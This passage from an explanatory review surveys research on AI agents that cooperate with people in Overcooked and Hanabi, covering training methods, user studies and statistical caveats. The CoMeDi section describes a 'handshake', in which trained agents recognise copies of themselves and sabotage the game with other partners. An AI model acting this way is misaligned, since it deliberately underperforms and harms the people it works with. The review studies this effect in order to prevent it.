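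This kitchen also shows how self-play produces a poor partner. Human players use both of its pots, but the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent waited for soup from the top pot, which nobody was filling. The model-trained agent had practised with a cook that used both pots, and it learned to use whichever suited the situation.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-based agents usually played as if everyone would go round the ring in one direction for any given part of the job. People have no such preference, so they met the agent head-on, and it kept pushing until they gave way. The model-trained agent was more flexible when carrying onions to the pots, tending to take whichever route fitted the human's choice. But when bringing a plate for a finished soup, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was standing in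 the way.

These descriptions are the researchers' own observations rather than measurements, but another group found a similar problem in the same kitchen. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with several agents. Teams scored 2.08 on average with the self-play agent and 3.25 with an expert human partner. Players complained that the self-play agent and one of the others often blocked their way or just stood around the onions.

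### A planner with the right model and the wrong one

Carroll and colleagues also built agents that plan instead of learning a policy. Their *coupled planner* looks for the best joint plan for both cooks, carries out its own first action, sees what its partner actually did and then plans again. It scored higher than the agents trained by self-play when paired with a copy of itself, but when paired with the proxy, it scored far below a planner with an accurate model of its partner.

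When the partner departs from the plan, the coupled planner makes a new one from the partner's actual position, but the new plan still assumes that the partner will move perfectly from then on. Carroll and colleagues noticed that much of the loss came from this assumption, because humans play much more slowly than a perfect partner would.

A second planner used a model of its partner to predict what the partner would do in each future state it considered, and planned its own actions around those predictions. It did much better than the coupled planner when its model was the exact proxy, but it could do far worse with the ordinary partner model, because the two cooks got stuck in loops that lasted until the end of the game. Herben (2023) reran the planners for a bachelor's thesis, *The Effects of Heuristic Optimisations on Planning Algorithms Within Cooperative AI*, and reports that the second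 planner had scored zero in half of the original evaluations.

The loops arose because nothing in these games was random. To keep the search manageable, Carroll and colleagues made the partner model and the proxy always take their most probable action. Suppose the planner and the proxy stand face to face in a narrow gap. The model predicts that the proxy will step aside, so the planner tries to walk forward. The proxy tries to walk forward too, and neither moves. The planner is now in the same state, gets the same wrong prediction and repeats the same action. A loop can also run through several states, since each state fully determines the next.

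An exact model prevents this, because the planner predicts the collision and can choose a route that leads to a delivery. A wrong prediction would also matter less if either player sometimes acted at random, because this would eventually break the loop.

The rule for getting clones unstuck should have provided some of that randomness, but Herben found a flaw in how the planner handled it. The rule depends on a record of the cook's recent positions, and because the search jumps between possible futures, the model inside the planner never had an accurate record. It therefore could not predict when a stuck partner would try something else. Herben added the record to each state in the search. The planner then scored at least as well as before in every case tested, though it needed more computation.

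The size of the gain from an exact model is less certain than the original results suggest. These planners were so slow that Carroll and colleagues tested them only in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, for 100 steps, and multiplied the scores by four. When Herben ran full games, an exact model improved scores little, and in one case the approximate model scored higher. Herben did find a gain in Asymmetric Advantages after going back to 100 steps. *Coupled and Model-based cooperative planning in Overcooked AI*, a second student project at the same university, by van Veen, reported that its results for both models matched the original.

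Herben's coupled planner also scored zero with the proxy in Cramped Room, for a reason unrelated to expectations. To save time, Carroll and colleagues had left out the option to put things down on counters. Both cooks picked up an onion when they needed a dish, and neither could get rid of it.

Even so, the difference between the planner and the model-trained agent came from how they used the model rather than how accurate it was. Both relied on clones trained on the same half of the data, but the planner often got stuck with the proxy while the model-trained agent did well. The planner based each action on one predicted move. The model-trained agent had practised with a partner that chose its moves at random according to the model's probabilities, so it had learned what to do when its partner didn't make the most likely move.

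*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) measures more directly how much error an agent can tolerate. Its agent takes as input an estimate of how rationally the partner plays. In Counter Circuit with a cloned human, small errors in that estimate had little effect on the score, but greatly overestimating the partner lowered it significantly. In chess, underrating the junior did more harm than overrating it, partly because the senior then set traps that the opponent avoided. Overcooked has no opponent to trap, and an agent loses most by waiting for help that doesn't come.

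### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk to play with the self-play, population-based or model-trained agent. Each person played with only one of the agents, in all five kitchens (a *between-subjects* design). Teams with the model-trained agent scored higher than teams with either of the other two agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of those two in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

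An analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would explain, gave *F*(2,224) = 6.49, *p* < .01. In pairwise comparisons, the model-trained agent was significantly better than the self-play agent (*p* = .01) and the population-based agent (*p* < .01). These figures imply that the choice of agent explained about 5% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for the other two variables in the analysis, the kitchen and the player's index number. The effect is modest, which is unsurprising when players vary so much.

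In some cases, people scored significantly more with the model-trained agent than human pairs scored with each other. The human pairs' scores came from the first 400 steps of much longer games, so those pairs had no reason to rush to deliver a last soup before step 400. Carroll and colleagues expected this to make little difference.

The main result depends somewhat on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, about one in seven, because they were incomplete or because the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating, for instance by getting in its way. They removed similar numbers for each agent (15, 11 and 15). With these games included, the overall test gave *F*(2,250) = 4.10, which the paper reports as *p* < .01 but which corresponds to a *p* of about .018. The advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = .06).

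The analysis also seems to have treated games rather than people as independent, although one skilled player could raise an agent's score in all five kitchens. With about 20 people per agent, the *p*-values probably understate the uncertainty. One peer reviewer pointed out that the error bars in the submitted version overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another asked about learning effects, since everyone played the kitchens in the same order. The fixed order should not favour any one agent, but it makes comparisons between kitchens less reliable because people had more practice in the later ones.

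### Why people narrowed the gap

The model-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues think the main reason is that people learn to work with an awkward partner, while the proxy plays the same way throughout.

In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play and population-based agents always went right and then down to deliver a soup after picking it up, even if someone was standing in the top right corner and the other route was clear. The proxy would keep getting in the way, but a person could notice the habit after a few deliveries and stay out of that corner.

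This kind of adaptation helps the self-play agents most, because they have the most rigid habits for people to learn. The model-trained agent causes fewer problems in the first place. However, its training partner never learned anything during a game, so the agent had no chance to learn that a person might come to understand its signals, or take over one job once the agent had shown that it would do another.

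The partner model was also less accurate for people than for the proxy. Carroll and colleagues checked how well each agent's assumptions about its partner predicted what people did in the study. The self-play and population-based agents in effect assume a partner like themselves, and they predicted human actions badly, even though the researchers set a minimum probability of 0.001 for the correct action. This minimum helped these two agents most because they so often gave the correct action almost no probability. The cloned models predicted people reasonably well.

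How well the clone predicted people may also explain the differences between kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the model-trained agent had no clear lead, the clone was a very poor model of people, so the agent was still adapted to the wrong behavior. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one side of Asymmetric Advantages, where the clone was good and training had gone well, the agent outscored both rivals as well as the human pairs. Carroll and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation. The two kitchens with poor clones also differ from the others in that they require or reward passing items over a counter.

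Better models of human players do seem to help. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) started from a model of optimal play and adjusted it with human data, on the assumption that people act more like an expert than like a random player. The limited data could then be used to capture human mistakes instead of teaching the model how to play. The models needed far less human data, and agents that used them were often, though not always, better teammates.

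The people in the study played with slightly different agents from those in the simulations, which may explain a small part of the difference between the two sets of results. After the study, Carroll and colleagues improved the agents' training settings and updated the simulation results, but they did not repeat the study.

### Knowledge of people, or just more practice?

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the model-trained agent may have been a better partner because its training was more varied, not because it had learned how people play. A cloned human acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with a cloned human encounters many more situations. An agent that has sometimes found the bottom pot half full during training will be able to use it, whether a person or a random process put the onions there.

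They gave two pieces of evidence against this explanation. Population-based training should expose an agent to more varied partners than self-play does, yet the population-based agent failed in much the same way. The coupled planner is stronger evidence. It replans from whatever state it is in, so no situation is unfamiliar to it, but it still did badly with the proxy.

The evidence from the population-based agent is weak, because three agents that train together can easily settle on the same habits. If all three use only the top pot, none learns about the bottom one. The planner shows that false expectations alone can ruin a team, but it was tested in only two kitchens, and it cannot show how much of the self-play agent's failure had the same cause. The planner that used the clone also gives some support to the rival explanation, since it had a model of human play but got stuck when all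 randomness was removed.

One reviewer thanked Carroll and colleagues for adding a fairer comparison, using a partner that plays optimally except for random errors and so requires no human data. The review does not include the result.

Preparing for a variety of partners also has a drawback when several ways of cooperating are equally good. *Human-AI Collaboration*, a post about the paper by one of its authors, gives the example of two players who must both say "heads" or both say "tails". A player who knows that the partner is human can probably guess which word they will choose, but no strategy works with every possible partner. By this argument, an agent that prepares for everyone coordinates less well with people than it could if it used knowledge of how people play.

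Carroll and colleagues accepted that reinforcement learning over a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They had trained a separate agent for each kitchen and proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of working together. Later researchers tested whether variety alone is enough, among them Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, and Gessler and colleagues.

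## Overcooked without human data: many partners or many kitchens

Strouse and colleagues tested whether varied partners could replace the human data that Carroll and colleagues had used. They trained an agent with 96 artificial partners and no human games. People served more soups with it than with an agent trained alongside models that imitated human play.

*Fictitious Co-Play* has two stages. The first trains 32 agents separately by self-play, varying only the random weights each network starts with. Separate runs can settle on different habits, such as going round a ring-shaped kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. The method keeps three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a middle version that earns about half the final score, and the finished agent. The early versions serve as less skilled partners and need no extra training, since every run passes through them.

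They then froze all 96 partners and trained a new agent as the best response to the whole group. If *P* is the group and *S*(*π*, *a*) is the team's score when agent *a* cooks with partner *π*, the new agent maximises

E[*S*(*π*, *a*)], with *π* drawn at random from *P*

The new agent's network has a memory of the game so far, which lets the agent adjust to what its partner has done. The new agent had to do all the adapting because its partners were frozen and could not adjust to it.

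### Why the unskilled partners mattered

Strouse and colleagues left out some kinds of variety to find out which ones helped. The table gives the average number of soups per game across the five kitchens, with two kinds of test partner.

| Partners in training | Soups with a human proxy | Soups with an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, three versions of each | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 32 finished agents | 4.7 | 1.0 |
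| 32 finished agents with differently built networks | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| 4 agents, three versions of each | 8.4 | – |

Training with 32 experts produced a poor partner, while training with 12 partners of mixed skill produced a fairly good one. Using more than 32 runs barely improved the results (10.4 soups with 64 runs and 10.8 with 128).

An untrained network is a very poor model of a human cook, but it gives the agent practice with a partner who contributes nothing and may be in the way. This practice proved useful because Strouse and colleagues later found, in a study with people, that humans spent little of each game moving. Agents trained by self-play alone rarely meet a partner who stands still, so they don't learn to work around one. The individual partner models could therefore be inaccurate, as long as together they covered what a person might do.

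### Results with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen with four different agents. Besides the Fictitious Co-Play agent, there were agents trained through self-play, in a population of 32 agents, with a model trained to imitate people, and through the version of Fictitious Co-Play that used only fully trained partners.

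Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more soups than teams with any other agent (*t* = 12.3 against self-play, 8.2 against the population and 7.8 against the agent trained with a cloned human). The agent trained with a cloned human also beat self-play (*t* = 4.5). All four comparisons come from one analysis with roughly equal numbers of games per agent, so the *t*-values also indicate the relative sizes of the differences. Human data raised the score above self-play, as Carroll and colleagues had found, but varied partners raised it about 2.7 times as much.

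The version trained only with fully trained partners also did badly with people. Fictitious Co-Play beat it (*t* = 14.4), so including weak partners in training helped outside simulation too.

One reason for the results is how the agents used the pots. In kitchens with two pots, people used both almost equally, and so did the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which used its preferred pot 55.5% of the time. All the other agents strongly preferred one pot, a fault that Carroll and colleagues had also seen in their self-play agents.

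The comparison with the cloned human is uneven, however, because one agent trained with 96 artificial partners and the other with a single clone of human players. The clones also learned from less data than those in the original study, 12,000 steps of play per kitchen instead of 18,000 by Strouse and colleagues' count, and they performed worse in two of the five kitchens. An agent trained with dozens of different clones might have done better. Strouse and colleagues cite a study in which training with several clones produced a more robust partner than training with one, though only in tests with other programs.

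The researchers' own method also used human data in a small, indirect way. They trained the agent without human games, but they chose which agents to test with people by their scores with other programs, including the human proxy.

The results weaken the argument that Carroll and colleagues drew from their population of three. The population of 32 clearly beat self-play and scored about as well with people as the agent trained with a cloned human.

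### A partner who prefers tomatoes

All 96 partners in Fictitious Co-Play learned to maximise the game's score, although some did so poorly. A person may want something else. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, illustrated this problem with a kitchen called Distant Tomato. A soup could contain three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes were so far away that onion soup was the better choice. Every partner Fictitious Co-Play produced for this kitchen cooked only onion soup.

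The final agent had therefore never worked with anyone who used tomatoes. When a human partner began a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot, and the mixture was worth nothing. More runs of the same kind would not have helped, because cooking onion soup was the right solution to the problem in each run.

Yu and colleagues' solution, *Hidden-Utility Self-Play*, gives some of the training partners a private goal. Each pair consists of an agent that maximises the game's score and a partner that maximises its own reward:

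*R*_w = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*φ*ₘ

Each *φ* records whether an event, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, has happened, and each *w* is a random weight. A partner with a large positive weight on tomatoes and a negative one on onions will cook tomato soup even though it scores less. Yu and colleagues trained many such pairs and kept the partners whose behaviour differed most, measured by how often each event occurred. They then added partners that played for the game's score and trained the final agent with all 36.

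For any fixed way of playing, some private reward provably makes it part of an equilibrium, so in principle this method can produce any partner who doesn't adapt. In practice, the random weights cover only the events that the designers listed, so although the method needs no recordings of people, it does need a good guess about what they might care about.

The largest gains came with simulated partners. With a scripted cook in Distant Tomato that only put tomatoes in pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 16 points, two related methods scored 20 and 23, and Yu and colleagues' agent scored 278. With models cloned from human games in three onion-only kitchens, Yu and colleagues' agent did slightly better than the others in one kitchen and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Yu and colleagues found that these clones cover only a narrow part of what people do, so tests with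 them may miss the differences that the method is meant to handle.

Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, in five groups with one kitchen each. They first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, preferring the new agent by a clear margin. They then played for the highest score. The agents did about equally well in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but the new one was significantly better in Counter Circuit, where it passed onions over the counter more often. In another new kitchen, Many Orders, teams scored 383 with the new agent and between 317 and 324 with the others, mainly because the other agents neglected the middle pot.

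In Distant Tomato, the difference with people was more modest than with the script. The new agent wrongly added an ingredient to a pot with tomatoes 0.21 times on average, compared with 0.37 for Fictitious Co-Play. It correctly added a tomato 1.41 times, and no other agent ever did so. When people preferred onions, all the agents scored about the same, with 340 for the new agent and 344 for Fictitious Co-Play, so preparing for unusual tastes barely lowered its score with partners who had ordinary ones.

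### Partners with incompatible habits

Separate self-play runs may also produce many partners that differ only in trivial ways. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot make different moves, but either could work with the other's partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes counting two conventions as different only if players from them work badly together. Its method, CoMeDi, builds a group of conventions one at a time. Each new convention *π* maximises

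*J*(*π*, *π*) − *α* · *J*(*π*, *π*\*) + *β* · *J*_M(*π*, *π*\*)

*J*(*π*, *π*) is the score when both players follow the new convention, and *J*(*π*, *π*\*) is the score when one player follows it and the other follows *π*\*, the most compatible earlier convention.

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and, for now, *β* is zero. A candidate that scores 10 with its own copy and 9 with an earlier convention is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. Another that scores 8 with its copy and 1 with the earlier convention is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. The method chooses the second because the first adds nothing the group couldn't already handle.

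Rewarding failure with other partners has a side effect, which the paper calls a *handshake*. A cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start of each game. If its partner picks up the plate, the cook recognises a copy of itself and works normally. Otherwise, it sabotages the game. The two conventions then look incompatible even if they divide the work in the same way, and neither would be useful preparation for working with a person.

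The last term in the formula, *mixed-play*, discourages this. For a random part of the game, players from the two conventions take turns at random. The new convention then takes over the kitchen as they left it and tries to earn as much as it can with its own copy. A player that finds a plate still on the counter can no longer infer that failure will be rewarded. In a small test game where two players try to land on the same space of a narrow beam, players trained without mixed-play stepped off the beam in 16% of games with another convention, while those trained with *β* at 0.25 or more never did.

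The final Overcooked agent learned from a group of eight conventions and played with 25 people. In Coordination Ring, its teams averaged 3.68, against 2.48 for a version without mixed-play, 2.24 for a method that counts any difference in moves as variety, and 2.08 for self-play. In Cramped Room, the average scores were 4.72, 4.28, 3.36 and 3.68, in the same order.

The paper also reports that CoMeDi surpassed human-level performance, because teams with an expert human scored only 3.25 in Coordination Ring (*p* = .045). The expert's partners were eight other people, who played in person after trying all the AI agents. A *p*-value just below .05 is weak evidence with so few people, drawn from a different group. The result in Cramped Room was much clearer (*p* < .0001), but the version without mixed-play also beat the expert there. Outscoring a human in a fast game may depend partly on quick,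 accurate movement, so it doesn't necessarily mean the agent understood its partner better.

Cooking skill probably explains part of CoMeDi's lead over self-play too. When each agent was paired with a copy of itself in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent served 5.36 soups and the self-play agent served 3.47. The people in the study also didn't play with any agent from Fictitious Co-Play or any agent trained on human data.

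The researchers trained a classifier to match situations from the human games to the eight conventions. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people most often followed the first convention, which was the ordinary self-play policy. They may have adapted to the CoMeDi agent they were playing with, so this doesn't show how they would have cooked with another partner. But if most people can follow a self-play convention, incompatible habits are unlikely to be the main reason the self-play agent did so badly.

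### How much new situations explain

Gessler and colleagues tested the other explanation, that agents fail with new partners because they end up in situations they have never seen. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play that started each game partway through. To collect the starting points, they paired the agents with one another and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. Each agent then played on from randomly chosen states with a copy of itself. They refreshed the collection ten times during training and kept the total amount of training the same.

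No agent trained with another agent, so the group had no chance to agree on a convention. The agents could learn only how to recover from problems, such as two onions already being in the wrong pot.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with own copy | Ordinary self-play: with another agent | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
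| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled the scores with another agent in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. In Forced Coordination, they almost eliminated the drop in score from changing partners. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failures, so the original Overcooked kitchens are unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

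The results support a slightly weaker claim. Over the three difficult kitchens, the loss from changing partners fell 57%, from 283 points to 123. In Coordination Ring, teams still lost 71 points, the value of more than three soups. Some of that loss may come from real disagreements about which way to walk, and some from situations missing from the saved states. The saved states also came from games among the same ten agents that later served as one another's test partners. An agent that has to work with a person would need another source of starting states.

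All these partners were programs, and in the easiest kitchens an agent's success with programs is a poor guide to its success with people. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents lost only 2 points when paired with each other, but Carroll and colleagues found that self-play agents did worse with people than the agent trained on human data. Gessler and colleagues also tested the published agents from Carroll and colleagues' study. When they put plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The agent trained with a human model had this problem too, so learning from one typical player had not prepared it for an untidy partner.

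OvercookedV2 was designed so that experience of more situations would not be enough. Each cook can see only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes, and sometimes only one cook knows which soup to make and has to tell the other, perhaps by demonstrating the recipe. In tests with programs, varying the starting states did not solve these kitchens. Every method did badly in many of them, especially where two players had to work out a shared code during the game.

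### One partner in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, took up the idea of training a single agent on many kitchens, using an agent that only ever played with its own copy. Fictitious Co-Play averages the score over many partners in one kitchen. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, averages it over many kitchens with one partner:

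E[*S*(*a*, *a*, *m*)], with *m* drawn at random from the set of kitchens

They first tried it in a simple game. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid. They earn 3 points for each step they stand on different green squares, and lose 1 point every step of the game. In the original layout, both squares are equally far away, so each player can go to either as long as they choose different ones. Two self-play agents from separate runs often choose the same square. Fictitious Co-Play learns to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails when the squares are moved to positions it has not seen.

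Jha and colleagues trained their agent on random positions and held out the original layout. A perfect pair spends three steps walking, at −1 each, and then gains 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191 out of 200, or 0.955. Agents from separate runs of the new method scored 0.931 together in the held-out layout.

When the squares move in every game, a habit such as "red goes up" stops working, so the agent needs a rule that depends on the situation. Agents trained in separate runs are more likely to learn the same rule if it follows from the task. One such rule would be "take the nearer square", but it doesn't determine which square to take in the original layout, where the distances are equal. The high score there suggests that the agents had also learned to respond to each other's movements, or that agents from separate runs had learned the same way to break ties.

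For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places pots, plates, onions and serving counters at random, and may rotate the result. It can make about 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and it checks that a team can make soup in each one it generates. In an earlier project, agents trained on generated kitchens did poorly with new partners, and Jha and colleagues point out that the project did not exclude impossible kitchens. They trained every method they compared, including their own, for 3 billion steps. At the speed they report, this takes about five hours on one graphics card.

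Training in many kitchens also exposes an agent to the kind of unfamiliar situations that Gessler and colleagues had to collect from other agents. An agent trained in thousands of kitchen layouts has often encountered plates and onions in odd places, even if it has only ever played with a copy of itself.

Jha and colleagues report that their agent scored higher with human partners than agents trained with population-based methods, among which they count Fictitious Co-Play. People also rated it a better partner than all the other agents. Because the reported advantage in scores is only over the population-based agents, the study is better evidence that people liked cooking with the agent than that it beats every other method. Still, it shows that variety in the task can help an agent work with people even when it has trained with only one partner.

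### What human data can still add

In Strouse and colleagues' study, human data made an agent a more agreeable partner without making the team more productive. People served about the same number of soups with the agent trained with a cloned human as with the agent from the population of 32, but they significantly preferred the one trained with the clone (*p* = .003). They preferred Fictitious Co-Play to both, though only slightly over the agent trained with the clone (*p* = .047), and some people preferred other agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination.

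Simulations also suggest that human data can help in particular kitchens. The CoMeDi researchers paired several agents with one from Carroll and colleagues' population. In Forced Coordination, the agent trained on human data scored 1.44 and CoMeDi's agent scored 0.37. CoMeDi's agent did better or about as well in the other four kitchens. The researchers suspect that the agents that did best in Forced Coordination happened to share their partner's habits.

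Training partners can be varied and still draw on human data. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes GAMMA, which learns a generative model of how partners play and uses it to produce training partners. The model can learn from simulated agents, human games or both. Because human games are scarce, one version learns first from a large simulated population, which supplies variety, and then from a small amount of human data, which shifts the model towards how people play. This avoids the main weakness of training with a single clone of human players, which averages their different styles into one. In the user study, people played with nine different agents in random order, so the researchers could compare these sources of partners directly.

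Other improvements have so far been tested only with simulated partners. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) gave an agent extra rewards for trying rare actions and for responding to a model of its human partner. In three Overcooked kitchens, the agent scored about 20% higher with cloned players than earlier methods did. Yu and colleagues found that such clones reproduce little of what people do, so the gain may not carry over to human partners.

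Human games can also supply general rules instead of a model to imitate. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 games in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a car at a crossing. Going first earned a bonus, changing speed lost points, and a collision lost both players many points. In successful games, it soon became clear who would go first, one player yielded while the other took priority, and the player with the better position or speed usually went first. The researchers gave language models these three principles and trained small, fast agents to follow the resulting behaviour. In live games with people, the total score was nearly four times the baseline strategy's and 43% higher than when two humans played together. However, the crossing game is much simpler than Overcooked and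 has a clear question of who should yield.

A partner model can also help the human player. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a program to predict an Overcooked agent's next few actions and drew them as arrows on the player's screen. The program learned from recordings of the agent playing with a copy of itself and with artificial partners of varying skill, so it needed no human data. It also required no changes to the agent. The researchers tested it with self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents and report that human-AI teams performed better when people could see the predictions.

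## Hanabi: private conventions and two ways to avoid them

Cooks in Overcooked can mostly see what needs doing, but each Hanabi player lacks information that the others have, and the team has few ways to pass it on. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, describes it as a type of cooperative solitaire.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team builds one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player game, which most experiments use, each player holds five cards.

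On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards of that kind, as in "your second and fourth cards are red". Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, and the team gets a token back when it discards a card or completes a pile. The team loses one of its three lives when it plays a card that doesn't fit. The game ends when the team loses its last life or completes every pile, or when each player has taken one more turn after someone draws the last card. Under the strict rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but some researchers let it keep its points.

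Hints are scarce. A two-player team can play or discard at most 42 cards, and a perfect score takes 25 plays, which leaves at most 17 discards. Each discard recovers one hint token, so with the eight original tokens and four from completed piles, the team can give at most 29 hints. Fully identifying a card usually takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its number. A single hint can point out several cards, but a team still gains a lot if its hints convey more than their literal content.

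### Codes that only one team knows

Agents that train together develop conventions that let a hint convey more than its literal meaning. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a pair that averaged 24.17 points and played a perfect game 58.6% of the time. In this pair's code, "red" or "yellow" meant "play your newest card", and the partner immediately did so over 80% of the time. Players usually know least about their newest card, so this code gets a card played with one hint instead of two. Roughly 40% of what the agents learned about their hands came from conventions, and the rest came from literal hints and counting cards.

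Suppose that, early in training, one agent happens to hint "red" slightly more often when its partner's newest card is playable. The partner then gains a little by playing that card after "red", which makes the hint more useful, so training strengthens the habit in both agents. The choice of red is arbitrary, and in another training run the same thing may happen with blue. Self-play never penalises the choice because both agents always use the same code.

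The highest-scoring methods rely even more on knowing how the partner plays. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) introduced SPARTA, which adds search to a policy that both players have agreed on, called the *blueprint*. The searching player keeps a list of the hands it could be holding. After each action by its partner, it removes the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different action. On its own turn, it samples hands from the list, simulates the rest of the game after each possible action, and picks the action with the best average score.

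SPARTA raised a blueprint's average score from 24.08 points to 24.53 when one player searched and 24.61 when both did. The share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 75.5%. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that top human pairs might manage 60% to 70% when they aim for perfect games, though no reliable statistics exist. Some deals make a perfect score impossible, so the best possible average is below 25. A later search method, in *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021), reached 24.62, which is within the margin of error of SPARTA's 24.61.

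SPARTA depends on having an exact model of its partner. If the blueprint uses "red" to mean "play your newest card" and a stranger says "red" just to identify some red cards, SPARTA rules out every hand in which the newest card is unplayable, possibly including the hand it actually holds. Even two copies of SPARTA do badly if each searches while assuming that the other follows the blueprint. So when both search, each has to repeat its partner's calculation using the same random numbers. Lerer and colleagues left imperfect partner models to future work.

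Hu and colleagues tested how well agents with different private conventions play together. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), a strong self-play method that had also produced SPARTA's best blueprint. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent used a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card".

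### Other-Play: train with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *Other-Play*, changes what the agent maximises in training. Let *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂) be the average score when the two players follow policies *π*₁ and *π*₂. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))], with *φ* drawn at random from Φ

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its situations, observations and actions without changing the rules or the payoffs. *φ*(*π*₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If *π*₂ pulls lever 4 and *φ* swaps levers 4 and 7, then *φ*(*π*₂) pulls lever 7.

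A variant of the lever game shows the effect. Nine levers still pay 1 point if both players choose the same one, but the tenth pays only 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 in training. Other-Play treats those nine levers as interchangeable, so the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of them, and an agent that chooses one can expect only 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, because its payoff is different, so two players who choose it always match and earn 0.9 per game.

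Other-Play therefore picks the one lever that self-play would never choose. It would pick that lever even if it paid only 0.12, because guessing among the others pays 1/9 on average. Hu and colleagues ran both methods 30 times. The Other-Play agents scored 0.9 with partners from other runs, while the self-play agents failed to coordinate.

The choice makes sense if the partner reasons the same way. Hu and colleagues prove that when both designers use Other-Play, neither can gain by switching to another training method, and that no other arrangement with this property scores higher. The proof assumes that the levers have no labels. People can often use labels to coordinate, but Other-Play deliberately ignores them. For example, two strangers facing a numbered row of levers might both pull number 1.

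In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable like the nine levers, and there are 120 ways to rearrange them. In every training game, each player sees the colours shuffled in its own random way, so one player's red may be the other's blue. Hints keep their literal meaning, because the cards and piles are recoloured along with them. But the agents can't develop a code in which "red" means "play your newest card", because the partner sees "red" as a different colour from game to game.

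The next table shows the average scores of 12 agents per method, from three training runs with each of four network designs. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | With own copy | With another of the 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
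| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowers self-play scores and greatly improves cross-play scores. But the extra task, which is unrelated to symmetry, improved cross-play more on its own than Other-Play did. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on literal information.

The benefit of Other-Play may also depend on how the agents are trained. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) added it to three self-play methods, with ten agents for each version. Cross-play scores fell for all three methods, though each drop was only about one to two standard errors. SAD's score fell from 14.12 to 11.35. Without Other-Play, their SAD agents were already far more compatible with each other than those in the earlier study, perhaps because their network designs differed less.

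### Twenty people and two bots

Hu and colleagues also tested Other-Play with 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a published self-play bot, without knowing anything about either. The order alternated between participants. Because some deals are much harder than others, the researchers used every deal twice, with a different person and a different bot each time.

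| Bot | Average score with people | Standard error | Games in which the team lost all its lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 15.75 | 1.23 | 45% |
| Self-play | 9.15 | 1.18 | 85% |

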